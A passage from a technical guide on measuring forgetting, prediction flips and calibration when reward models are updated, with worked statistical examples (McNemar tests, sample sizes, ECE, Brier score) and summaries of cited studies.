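The protection is approximate because it holds exactly only for infinitely small steps and because g_ref is a noisy estimate, since each of the eight GPUs in the experiment used two old comparisons at a time. It also covers only the average old loss, so an update can make a rare kind of old judgement worse if it makes the common kinds slightly better. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original method imposes a separate constraint for each earlier task, which takes a lot of computation when there are many tasks. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaced these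 with a single constraint on the average old loss. *HPSv3++* follows that rule, although it names its method after *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), which stores gradient directions from the old task and keeps every update perpendicular to them.

| Model | Old test set | New set: aesthetics | New set: following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
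| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the projected update | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After a second training stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The update started from the model in the second row. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the old test set and raised it by 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new ones. But the original HPSv3, on its older base model, had already scored 74.5% on the new aesthetic set, so most of the aesthetic gain may have been a recovery of accuracy lost when the base model changed. The original's score is inflated, though, because when cleaning the new data, the researchers discarded pairs on which both HPSv3 and a second model disagreed with the annotator, which removed some of HPSv3's mistakes from the test.

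The table can't show whether the projection had any effect, because neither the ablation nor the appendix includes a model fine-tuned on the same new data without it. The training run made a single pass with a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so accuracy on earlier batches might have fallen by only about one point even without the projection. The paper calls the method "effective at preventing forgetting" but doesn't measure its benefit. Ordinary replay would have been a useful second baseline, since the method already requires access to the old comparisons.

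The second stage raised accuracy on the old test set by ten points, and a gain that large needs explaining as much as a loss would. That stage used unlabelled images from several generators, and one of its objectives ranks images from different generators against each other. If the old test pairs often compared a strong generator with a weak one, the model could score well by recognising which generator made each image. This is speculation, but a developer who sees such a jump should test the model on pairs where both images come from the same generator.

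### A reward predictor that kept its knowledge under replay

The main evidence of forgetting in the robot experiments with reward models was that policies behaved badly. Nijjer (2026) shows in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* why that evidence can mislead. Nijjer trained a game-playing agent on four small gridworld tasks in turn and kept all its past experience for replay. The agent's world model learns to predict what will happen next, and its actor chooses the moves. The world model's reward head predicts the reward at each step.

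Nijjer measured what the reward head retained by taking its average predicted reward at steps where the agent succeeded and subtracting its average prediction at steps with no reward. The retention ratio is this difference at the end of training divided by the difference just after the agent learned the task. Nijjer had preregistered a prediction that the reward head would forget selectively. On the task that the agent always forgot, the ratios in three runs were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the prediction was wrong. The actor's average return on that task fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the 0.6 that the study required for a pass.

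The reward head also stayed accurate on the failing actor's own attempts, with a difference of 0.87 versus 0.90 on stored episodes, and it gave no reward to failures. So a policy can lose a skill even though its reward signal for that skill is intact. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model has forgotten something therefore has to test the reward model itself.

This is encouraging evidence for replay, but it comes from three runs of a 17-million-parameter world model in simple gridworlds, where the reward is an objective fact and not a human preference. Without replay, the world model's representation of earlier tasks was completely overwritten. The ratio wouldn't carry over well to Bradley-Terry scores, because doubling all of a reward model's scores would give a ratio of 2 but leave its accuracy at ranking pairs unchanged.

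Nijjer froze the actor while the world model beneath it continued training on a second task without replay, and the actor's return on the first task fell to 0.07 or less in all three runs. The representations that the frozen actor took as input had changed. In a reward model built from a language model with a small scoring head on top, freezing the head would probably fail in the same way if an update changed the language model.

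### How these measures can mislead

An accuracy of 50% on preference pairs is what guessing gives, so small falls can be larger than they look. A drop from 0.64 to 0.57 is only seven points, but it wipes out half of the model's advantage over a coin toss. A retention ratio makes this visible:

retention on batch j = (R[T,j] − 0.5) / (R[j,j] − 0.5)

For Meta's October interactive batch, the ratio is 0.131 / 0.144, or 91%. Random label errors also don't hide the loss, because they shrink the numerator and denominator by the same factor. But the ratio becomes useless when the model barely learned the batch. If R[j,j] is 0.52, a one-point change in accuracy moves the ratio by 50 percentage points. On a benchmark with four responses to choose from, the developer should subtract 0.25 instead of 0.5.

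The forgetting measure is biased upward because it takes the best of several noisy scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a batch never changes, but each version's measured accuracy varies independently around it with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three earlier scores will be about 0.85 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points too high. Measured forgetting will then grow with the number of updates, even though there is no real forgetting. Backward transfer avoids this bias because it fixes the reference version in advance, provided the developer didn't use the test pairs to choose that version.

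A model that learned a batch poorly also has little accuracy to lose on it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks, each using images of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass over each task, a plain network had a backward transfer of −0.08. A network with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, had a worse backward transfer of −0.19 but a slightly higher final average accuracy, 0.55 compared with 0.53.

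The diagonal accuracies, measured just after the network learns each task, explain this. Final average accuracy equals the average of the diagonal plus (T−1)/T times backward transfer, so the plain network must have averaged only about 61% on tasks when it first learned them, compared with 73% for the protected one. When the plain network took five passes over each task, it first reached about 81% and then lost 40 points. In the same study, training a separate network for every task gave a backward transfer of zero, but final accuracy was only 56% after one pass. A report of backward transfer therefore needs to include the diagonal and final accuracies as well.

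Finally, an average can hide a large loss on one batch. If nine earlier batches each gain a point and a tenth loses nine, backward transfer is zero. The formula also gives every batch equal weight, so a batch with 300 test pairs counts as much as one with 10,000. Within a batch, overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a rare kind of judgement, because those pairs barely affect the total. We can't tell from the published figures whether the 1.3-point loss on Meta's October interactive batch was spread across the batch or concentrated in one kind of judgement.

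The developer should therefore build a second accuracy table with slices as its columns, and report the largest fall in either table alongside the average. This figure has the same bias as the forgetting measure, because with 30 slices, one will look bad by chance in almost every update. The largest fall is a reason to examine that slice more closely, but it does not yet prove that the model has forgotten anything.

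## Which judgements changed, and how many comparisons are needed to tell

A change in accuracy is a net figure. If an update corrects 50 of the old version's mistakes and introduces 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same although 100 verdicts have changed. To find the pairs that the old version judged correctly and the new one doesn't, a developer has to run both versions on the same pairs and compare their verdicts on each.

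A negative flip is a pair that the old version judged correctly and the new version judges wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test pairs, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers. They compared two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each network was right on 78.3% of test images, but the two differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no change in accuracy.

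Later studies found the same thing in language tasks. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, retrained sentence parsers, changing only the random seed, and negative flips still made up about 19% of the new parser's word-level errors. Cumulative retraining doesn't prevent flips either. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, retrained text classifiers on all the old and new data. Overall accuracy rose, but the new classifiers got some texts wrong that the old ones had got right. Averaging the old and new weights cut these flips by up to a factor of three.

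Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extended the measure to language model updates. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, since these can confuse users. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so a developer testing a reward model doesn't need that category.

Published accuracies only loosely bound how many judgements changed between versions of a reward model. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Meta's reward models scored 72.5% on September's static chats when first trained on them and 74.2% in December, so the two versions disagreed on at least 1.7% of those pairs (the difference in accuracy) and at most 53.3% (the sum of the error rates). Narrowing that range would require both versions' verdicts on individual pairs.

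Changing the random seed causes flips by itself, so a negative flip rate needs a baseline. The developer can retrain the old version on the same data with another seed and count the negative flips between the two copies. If an update produces 5% negative flips and a new seed alone produces 4%, most of the flips probably have little to do with the new data.

### Flips and margins in sequential preference training

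Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tracked preference pairs through two stages of training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply an implicit reward:

implicit reward of a response = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under a reference model)

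The constant β was 0.3. The training penalty has the Bradley-Terry form with implicit rewards in place of scores, so a separate reward model might forget in similar ways. But the study measures the implicit reward of a policy and does not test a separate reward model.

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained small added weight matrices, about 1% of the model's parameters, first on one objective and then on another. The second stage used no data from the first, so this was fine-tuning on new data alone. Four public datasets each supplied two objectives, and the team ran both orders:

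- HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with less than 1% overlap in prompts.
- HelpSteer2 has ratings from which the team built pairs for verbosity and for coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe response.
- UltraFeedback supplied pairs for instruction following and honesty, which tend to favour the same responses.

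Each stage trained on between about 1,900 and 9,000 pairs, and each test set had between 422 and 1,000. The accuracy figures are relative to the original Llama model. A pair counts as correct if training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other response, even if the other is still more probable. The starting model therefore scores 50% by definition.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on first objective, before and after second stage | Mean reward margin, before and after | Pairs whose own margin rose |
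|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.93 → 0.71 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.73 → 0.23 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.05 → 3.78 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.93 → 0.72 | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.07 → 16.93 | 71.8% |
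| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.62 → 1.23 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.20 → 15.11 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.33 → 13.11 | 78.3% |

In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training erased about two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness. In PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training did not reduce harmlessness, but helpfulness fell by ten points when the order was reversed. A developer who tested only harmlessness after an update could therefore conclude that sequential training is safe.

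The first-stage results gave some warning of later losses. In HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness to 41.1%. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective alone raised the other to at least 84%. A developer can run this check before an update by training a copy of the starting model on the new batch alone and testing it on older kinds of judgement. The check isn't reliable, though, and would have missed the ten-point loss in PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmlessness training left the untrained helpfulness objective at 51.4%.

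The mean reward margin can also be misleading. When PKU-SafeRLHF's harmlessness stage followed its helpfulness stage, the mean margin on helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The mean rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed the losses on others. A developer who records margins should look at the whole distribution, especially the pairs with margins near zero.

For individual pairs, Bhandari and colleagues used a different margin, the policy's average log-probability per token for the preferred response minus the same average for the rejected one. After coherence training, accuracy on verbosity fell by six points, yet the per-token margin rose on 60.9% of verbosity pairs. This may be because verbose responses are longer and averaging over tokens removes the direct effect of length. The per-token margin also ignores the starting model, so it measures something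 slightly different from accuracy.

The team then sorted the pairs by their per-token margin after the first stage and split them into quarters. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the average margin didn't change in the lowest quarter but fell by 0.093 in the highest. When honesty came first in UltraFeedback, the average margin rose by 0.019 in the lowest quarter and by 1.027 in the highest.

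Part of the HH-RLHF pattern may be regression to the mean. Chance in training gives some pairs unusually high margins after the first stage, and these will tend to fall after any further training, even if the model forgets nothing. Sorting the pairs by the margins of a second model, trained on the same data with another seed, would avoid this. Regression to the mean can't explain the UltraFeedback pattern, where the highest margins rose most. Scaling up every margin by the same factor would produce that pattern, because it adds most to the largest margins.

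### Did the new training oppose the old?

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second stage of training directly opposed the first. They measured the cosine between the gradients of the new and old objectives, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and +1 for identical ones. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs. The second stage moved the added weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of their overall size at the end of the first stage, in a direction almost perpendicular to those weights. The team concludes that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting and suggests gradual drift or unequal signal strength instead, but calls the evidence suggestive.

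If that is right, the gradient projection in *HPSv3++* would have helped little here, because it removes only the conflicting part of the update, which at a cosine of −0.007 is 0.7% of the update's length.

But the measurement may be too insensitive to rule out conflict. In UltraFeedback, the second stage clearly helped the first objective, yet the cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. Gradients from small batches contain a lot of noise specific to their examples, which pulls the cosine towards zero, and each run had only five to eight measurements. Small effects can also add up over hundreds of training steps.

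### Testing the difference between two versions

Suppose the old version gets 750 of 1,000 legacy pairs right and the new one gets 730. Both versions judged the same pairs, so most of the chance variation in difficulty affects them equally. If a developer ignores this and treats the results as two separate samples, the difference is about one standard error and looks like noise.

The test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses this. It ignores every pair on which the versions agree. If the update made no overall difference, each remaining pair is equally likely to be a negative or a positive flip, like a coin toss. For reasonably large numbers:

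z = (negative flips − positive flips) / √(negative flips + positive flips)

With 50 negative and 30 positive flips, z is 20 / √80 = 2.24. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time, so the 20-pair fall is significant at the usual 5% level.

The exact version of the test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 3.3% for the same data. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. The mid-p version gives 2.6% here. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 scenarios, which had up to 100 pairs each.

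A developer interested only in losses can use a one-sided test, which halves these probabilities. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided exact test to check whether compression has damaged a language model. In one case, accuracy across several benchmarks fell by only 0.79%, but the probability of such a result by chance was about 2 in 100,000. The paper keeps the exact test because it guarantees its false-alarm rate. For a reward model, where a missed loss can pass into the policy, the mid-p version is probably the better choice because it is more likely to detect a loss, even though it lacks that guarantee.

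The bound on disagreement makes it possible to test some published results without the individual verdicts. In the HH-RLHF run that lost 10.7 points of helpfulness, the error rate on 1,000 test pairs was 33.9% before the update and 44.6% after, so the verdict changed on at most 785 pairs. Even if all 785 changed, z would be 107 / √785 = 3.8, so the random choice of test pairs is very unlikely to explain the loss. The 2.7-point gain in instruction following would be statistically significant only if the two checkpoints disagreed on fewer than about 13% of the pairs. Each run used a single training seed, however, so neither calculation shows how much the results would vary with the seed.

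### How many pairs are needed

The number of pairs depends on the net loss and on how often the versions disagree. Let d be the disagreement rate and δ the net loss in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a standard formula gives:

N = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

With 5% negative flips and 3% positive flips, d is 0.08 and δ is 0.02, so N is (0.554 + 0.237)² / 0.0004, or about 1,570 pairs. A slightly simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives about 1,560. A one-sided test needs about 1,230 pairs.

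| Negative flips | Positive flips | Net loss | Pairs needed, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | 780 |
| 5% | 3% | 2 points | 1,570 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 3,530 |
| 4.5% | 3.5% | 1 point | 6,280 |

Halving the accuracy loss to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. More disagreement between the versions also raises that number, because extra flips in both directions add noise. If the developer ignored the pairing and compared accuracies of 75% and 73% as separate samples, the test would need about 7,500 pairs for each version. Kotawala warns against taking the answer from a sample-size calculator for separate samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. With three of the five calculators in the study, this gave half the correct number.

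A test on a small slice can detect only large losses. In a slice of 200 pairs with 16 flips, at least 12 must be negative for a one-sided exact test to reach the 5% level, which means a net loss of four points. With only four flips, even four negative ones are not enough, because that would happen one time in 16 if flips were equally likely in either direction. A non-significant result on a small slice is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept the judgement.

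### Testing many slices

If a developer tests 30 slices at the 5% level and the model has lost nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%, assuming the slices are independent. Testing again after every update increases that chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at a 5% level with 30 slices, each slice needs a p-value of 0.17% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and is at least as good at finding real losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/30, the next with 5%/29 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, which suits a search for slices to investigate.

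Stricter significance levels require more pairs. Under Bonferroni with 30 slices, detecting the change in the 5%-and-3% example in a single slice takes about 3,170 pairs, or about 95,000 for the whole set if every slice is that large. Few developers can collect that many. To use fewer pairs, a developer can name a few critical slices in advance, such as refusals, and collect enough pairs in each for a strict test. The developer can then screen the other slices at a more lenient level and retest any suspicious ones on fresh pairs.

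### Pairs that share a prompt

McNemar's test assumes that pairs flip independently. Pairs that share a prompt or a conversation often don't, because a change in how the model reads the prompt can affect them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing standard errors over groups of related questions. For flips, the developer can subtract positive from negative flips within each prompt, and then compute:

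z = sum of the net flips / √(sum of the squared net flips)

If every prompt has one pair, this is McNemar's formula. Suppose instead that the 80 flips come from 40 prompts, 25 with two negative flips each and 15 with two positive flips each. The net loss is still 20, but z falls to 20 / √160 = 1.58, which is no longer significant. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on the benchmark MMLU-Pro were too small for it to detect reliably, rising to six after allowing for questions grouped by subject.

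With few prompts, the developer can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups, so related items stay together.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A preference pair has two possible verdicts, so if two versions disagree, exactly one matches the human preference. A developer can therefore find every flip by comparing the two versions' verdicts, and needs labels only to tell which flips are positive.

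Let d be the share of pairs on which the versions disagree, and q the share of those disagreements that the new version wins. Positive flips make up dq of all pairs and negative flips d(1 − q). Subtracting gives:

change in accuracy = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

The pairs on which the versions agree cancel out, whether both versions are right or both are wrong. Kübler and colleagues derive the same relation for compressed models.

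This shortcut lets the developer test on many more pairs than the legacy pairs, which already have labels. Suppose the developer has 20,000 unlabelled response pairs from earlier rounds, none of them used in training. The two versions disagree on 1,600, so d is 8%. Annotators label a random 400 of these and agree with the new version on 150, so q is 37.5%. The estimated change in accuracy is 0.08 × (0.75 − 1) = −2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.8 to −1.2. Labelling pairs at random, whether or not the versions disagree on them, would take about 5,200 labels for the same precision.

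Likewise, in the sample-size example, only the disagreements need labels, which is about 125 of the 1,570 pairs. The annotators should not know which version prefers which response. The labelled disagreements must be a random sample, because choosing those with the largest changes in margin would bias q. Disagreements tend to be close calls, where annotators make more errors, so each one should get several independent labels.

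*Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, describes this approach for classifiers, running two of them on a billion unlabelled examples and labelling only the cases where they differ. It also shows how much unnecessary flips increase the number of labels needed. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91% and every disagreement is an improvement, ten labels are enough to establish the gain. If the classifiers' mistakes don't overlap at all, they disagree on 19% of examples, and establishing the same gain takes almost 1,000 labels.

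Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried this on a model that checks heart recordings for atrial fibrillation. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. The team estimated that the new version correctly cleared 87.5% of recordings without the condition, close to the 88.9% found on a separate, fully labelled set.

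The team couldn't make that estimate from the disagreements alone, because they wanted the new version's absolute performance. They had to assume a prevalence for the condition, and that the old version still performed as it had in an earlier test, where it cleared 72.7%. On the fully labelled set, the old version cleared 81.4%, so the improvement was 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points implied by the first estimate. The patients were different, which may explain part of the difference. A developer who needs only the change in accuracy can avoid these assumptions, but won't learn how many mistakes the two versions share.

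The shortcut also fails for some other measures. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that labelling the items on which two classifiers disagree is enough to tell which is more accurate, but may not be enough to tell which has the higher F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On benchmark items with four responses, two reward models can choose different responses and both be wrong, so a disagreement there may be neither a positive nor a negative flip.

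### Ties

People sometimes find neither response better. If the developer gives each version half credit on such a pair, the pair doesn't affect the change in accuracy, but it still counts as a disagreement. Suppose that, of the 400 labelled disagreements, the new version wins 130, loses 210 and ties 60. The change is 0.08 × (130 − 210) / 400 = −1.6 points. Dropping the ties and computing q from the other 340 would give −1.9 points, which overstates the loss because d still includes the tied pairs.

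The reward model can also produce ties, if it gives both responses the same score or its written verdict is that they are equal. Bhandari and colleagues give ties half credit. A version that moves from a correct verdict to a tie then loses half a point on that pair, so the simple formula no longer applies. The developer should count every pair on which the two verdicts differ as a disagreement, including those where only one version is tied, and label a random sample of them. The change in accuracy is then d times the average change in credit from the old version to the new.

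## Measuring calibration error on preference comparisons

Accuracy and flips depend only on which response gets the higher score, while calibration also depends on the margin between the scores. Before measuring calibration, a developer has to choose whose judgement decides which response is better.

### One vote, a majority or a share

Take again a large group of pairs in which 70% of annotators prefer response A and the reward model correctly assigns A 70%.

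| What the developer compares the model with | How often A wins | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen annotator per pair | 70% | 0 points |
| The share of all annotators who prefer A | 70% | 0 points |
| The majority of three annotators | 78% | 8 points |
| The majority of five annotators | 84% | 14 points |
| The majority of all annotators | 100% | 30 points |

A model that assigned 100% to A would look perfect in the last row, even though three annotators in ten disagree with it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) likewise argues that even a classifier that perfectly predicts the distribution of human judgements looks badly miscalibrated against majority labels.

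Correcting a model against majority labels can therefore make its calibration worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with three groups of points, including one where annotators split 70% to 30%. They applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by a single number. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against the majority labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against individual annotators' labels, because the correction increased the classifier's confidence on the disputed points.

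For most preference pairs, calibration is best measured against individual votes, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on individual labels estimates the probability that an annotator will choose a response. A developer with several votes per pair can use them all, but one random vote per pair also gives the right frequencies on average. On four image and language benchmarks, Tao and colleagues recalibrated classifiers about as well with one random annotation per item as with the full distribution. Extra pairs are therefore more useful than extra votes per pair for measuring calibration, although extra votes help a lot in measuring accuracy.

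Vote shares are a poor standard when a question has a correct answer. If three annotators work independently and each is right 80% of the time, a 2–1 majority has an 80% chance of being right, even though its vote share is only 67%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats agreement between vote shares and correctness as something to test rather than assume. For factual pairs, the developer should use verified answers where possible.

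### Computing expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies in groups of similar predictions, called bins. For each pair, the developer converts the margin between the two responses into a probability and records the model's confidence, meaning the probability of whichever response it favours. This always lies between 50% and 100%. The developer then sorts the pairs into bins by confidence and computes the average confidence in each bin and how often annotators agreed with the model. With n pairs in total:

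ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / n) × |agreement in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an example with 1,000 pairs and one vote on each:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Annotators agree | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 240 | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 0.000 |
| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 61% | 4 points | 0.008 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 68% | 7 points | 0.014 |
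| 80–90% | 160 | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 0.016 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 96% | 86% | 10 points | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.058. The model is overconfident in every bin except the lowest, so ECE also equals its average confidence (74.0%) minus its accuracy (68.2%). If some bins were underconfident, ECE would be larger than that difference.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and observed agreement on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows the confidence levels at which the errors occur.

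ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. If a reward model assigns 80% confidence to its choices on 100 refusal pairs and 100 maths pairs, and is right on 60 of the refusal pairs and all of the maths pairs, the bin appears perfectly calibrated. The developer should compute calibration separately for important categories of comparison.

### When the preferred response always comes first

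Preference datasets often store the preferred response first. If a developer computes the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency will be 100% in every bin. ECE then becomes 1 minus the average probability the model gives the preferred response. For the model in the table, ECE would be about 0.38 instead of 0.058.

The mistake also makes overconfidence look like better calibration. If the same model pushed every probability to 0% or 100%, this incorrect ECE would fall to about 0.32, although the model's real calibration would be far worse.

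Using the confidence of the favoured response or randomising the order avoids the problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, counts every pair in both orders, with the label reversed in the second copy. With an even number of equal-width bins from 0% to 100%, this gives the same ECE as the confidence method. With an odd number, the middle bin contains both copies of the closest pairs, so their errors cancel and the bin always looks perfectly calibrated. The copies add no new information, so 1,000 pairs counted twice still have the sampling error of 1,000 pairs.

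### What the Brier score and log loss add

The Brier score and log loss are computed for each pair and then averaged, without bins. If p is the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose:

Brier score = average of (1 − p)²

log loss = average of −log(p)

Lower is better for both. Bradley-Terry training minimises log loss. The table below shows how these measures differ when a model gives every pair the same margin. Doubling every margin from 1 to 2 raises the model's confidence from 73% to 88%, but its accuracy stays at 73%.

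| | Every margin is 1 | Every margin is 2 | Every margin is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The last column shows the main weakness of ECE, which gives a perfect score to an uninformative model that predicts 50% for every comparison. The Brier score and log loss penalise this model because they also measure how well a model separates likely winners from unlikely ones. For the doubled margins, the Brier score rises by 0.022, which is the square of the 0.15 calibration gap.

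Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds almost 1 to the Brier total but 6.9 to the log loss. This is useful if confident errors are especially harmful, but a few mislabelled pairs can dominate the result. If log loss rises while the Brier score stays flat, the developer should check the pairs with the largest penalties by hand.

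*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case where calibration changed but accuracy didn't. The study tested language models that judge which of two responses is better, using 1,000 prompts with ten votes each. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash adopting different personas, not from people. Temperature scaling left one judge's agreement with the majority at 80.7% but cut its ECE from 0.129 to 0.083. A developer who looked only at ECE would have picked this rescaled judge over another version, trained with a reward based on the Brier score, which had a slightly higher ECE of 0.088. But that version agreed with the majority on 87.1% of pairs, and its Brier score was 0.095, compared with 0.122 for the rescaled judge.

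### How much of the measured error is noise

The choice of bins affects ECE. With one bin, ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Splitting a bin can never lower ECE and usually raises it, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Ten equal-width bins from 0% to 100% leave only five for confidence between 50% and 100%, so two reports that both use "ten bins" may not be comparable. Putting the same number of pairs in each bin avoids nearly empty bins, but the boundaries then differ between models.

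ECE is also biased upward in small samples. Chance produces a gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, measured ECE will average about 0.07 with 200 pairs, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.07 on a 200-pair slice is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and a small slice will usually look worse than the whole legacy set.

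A developer can estimate this noise level by simulation. The simulation draws an artificial label for each pair using the model's own probability, so that the model is calibrated by construction, and then recomputes ECE across all pairs. The average over 1,000 repetitions is the ECE to expect from chance alone. If the real ECE exceeds 95% of the simulated values, the developer can reject perfect calibration at the 5% level. The same test works for any calibration measure, provided that the simulation uses the same pairs and bins.

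To compute a bootstrap interval, the developer resamples whole prompts and recomputes ECE each time. Resampling adds more noise, so the bootstrap values tend to be too high. If the measured ECE is 0.058 and the bootstrap average is 0.066, the difference of 0.008 estimates the bias, and subtracting it from the measured ECE gives 0.050. For a calibrated model, this correction removes only about 40% of the bias, so the developer still needs the simulated noise level.

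### Comparing two versions

To compare ECE between an old and a new reward model, the developer should use the same pairs, votes and bin boundaries for both. Each bootstrap sample should contain the same prompts for both models, and the developer records the difference in ECE for each sample. The middle 95% of those differences gives an approximate interval for the change.

The upward bias in measured ECE doesn't fully cancel when the old and new versions are compared. On 1,000 pairs, a calibrated old version might have a measured ECE of 0.03 because of noise, while a new version with a true ECE of 0.10 and errors in the same direction throughout would measure close to 0.10. The measured calibration loss would be about 0.07 instead of 0.10.

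The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem. The developer can subtract the old version's penalty from the new version's on each pair, then divide the average difference by its standard error. When all margins double from 1 to 2, this test needs about 230 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in log loss, compared with the 1,570 needed in the earlier example to detect a two-point fall in accuracy. Both scores also change when accuracy changes, so a worse score doesn't by itself show that calibration was lost.

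### Measuring calibration without bins

A fitted slope separates the two changes better. The developer fits one number, b, to held-out votes:

P(annotator agrees with the model) = sigmoid(b × size of the margin)

If b is 1, the margins have the right scale on average. A value below 1 means the model is overconfident, and doubling every margin halves b. For the model in the 1,000-pair table, b is about 0.61, so its margins are roughly 1.6 times too large. A likelihood-ratio test can check whether b differs from 1 by more than chance. But b can be 1 even if the model is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others.

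The statistician David Spiegelhalter published another test in 1986, based on the Brier score. If c is the model's confidence and y is 1 when the annotator agrees and 0 otherwise:

z = sum of (y − c)(1 − 2c) / √(sum of (1 − 2c)² c(1 − c))

For a calibrated model, z should usually lie between −2 and 2. In the 1,000-pair example it is about 7, so chance can't plausibly explain the overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this test too.

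Kernel estimators make fewer assumptions about the shape of the errors. For each prediction, the estimator averages the outcomes of other pairs, giving more weight to those with similar predicted probabilities, and compares this average with the prediction. Thies and colleagues use a version of this method for whole rankings and leave each item's own outcome out of its average. Unlike a binned estimate, a kernel estimate doesn't jump when a prediction crosses a bin boundary, but the developer must still choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, which has much the same effect as choosing a bin width.

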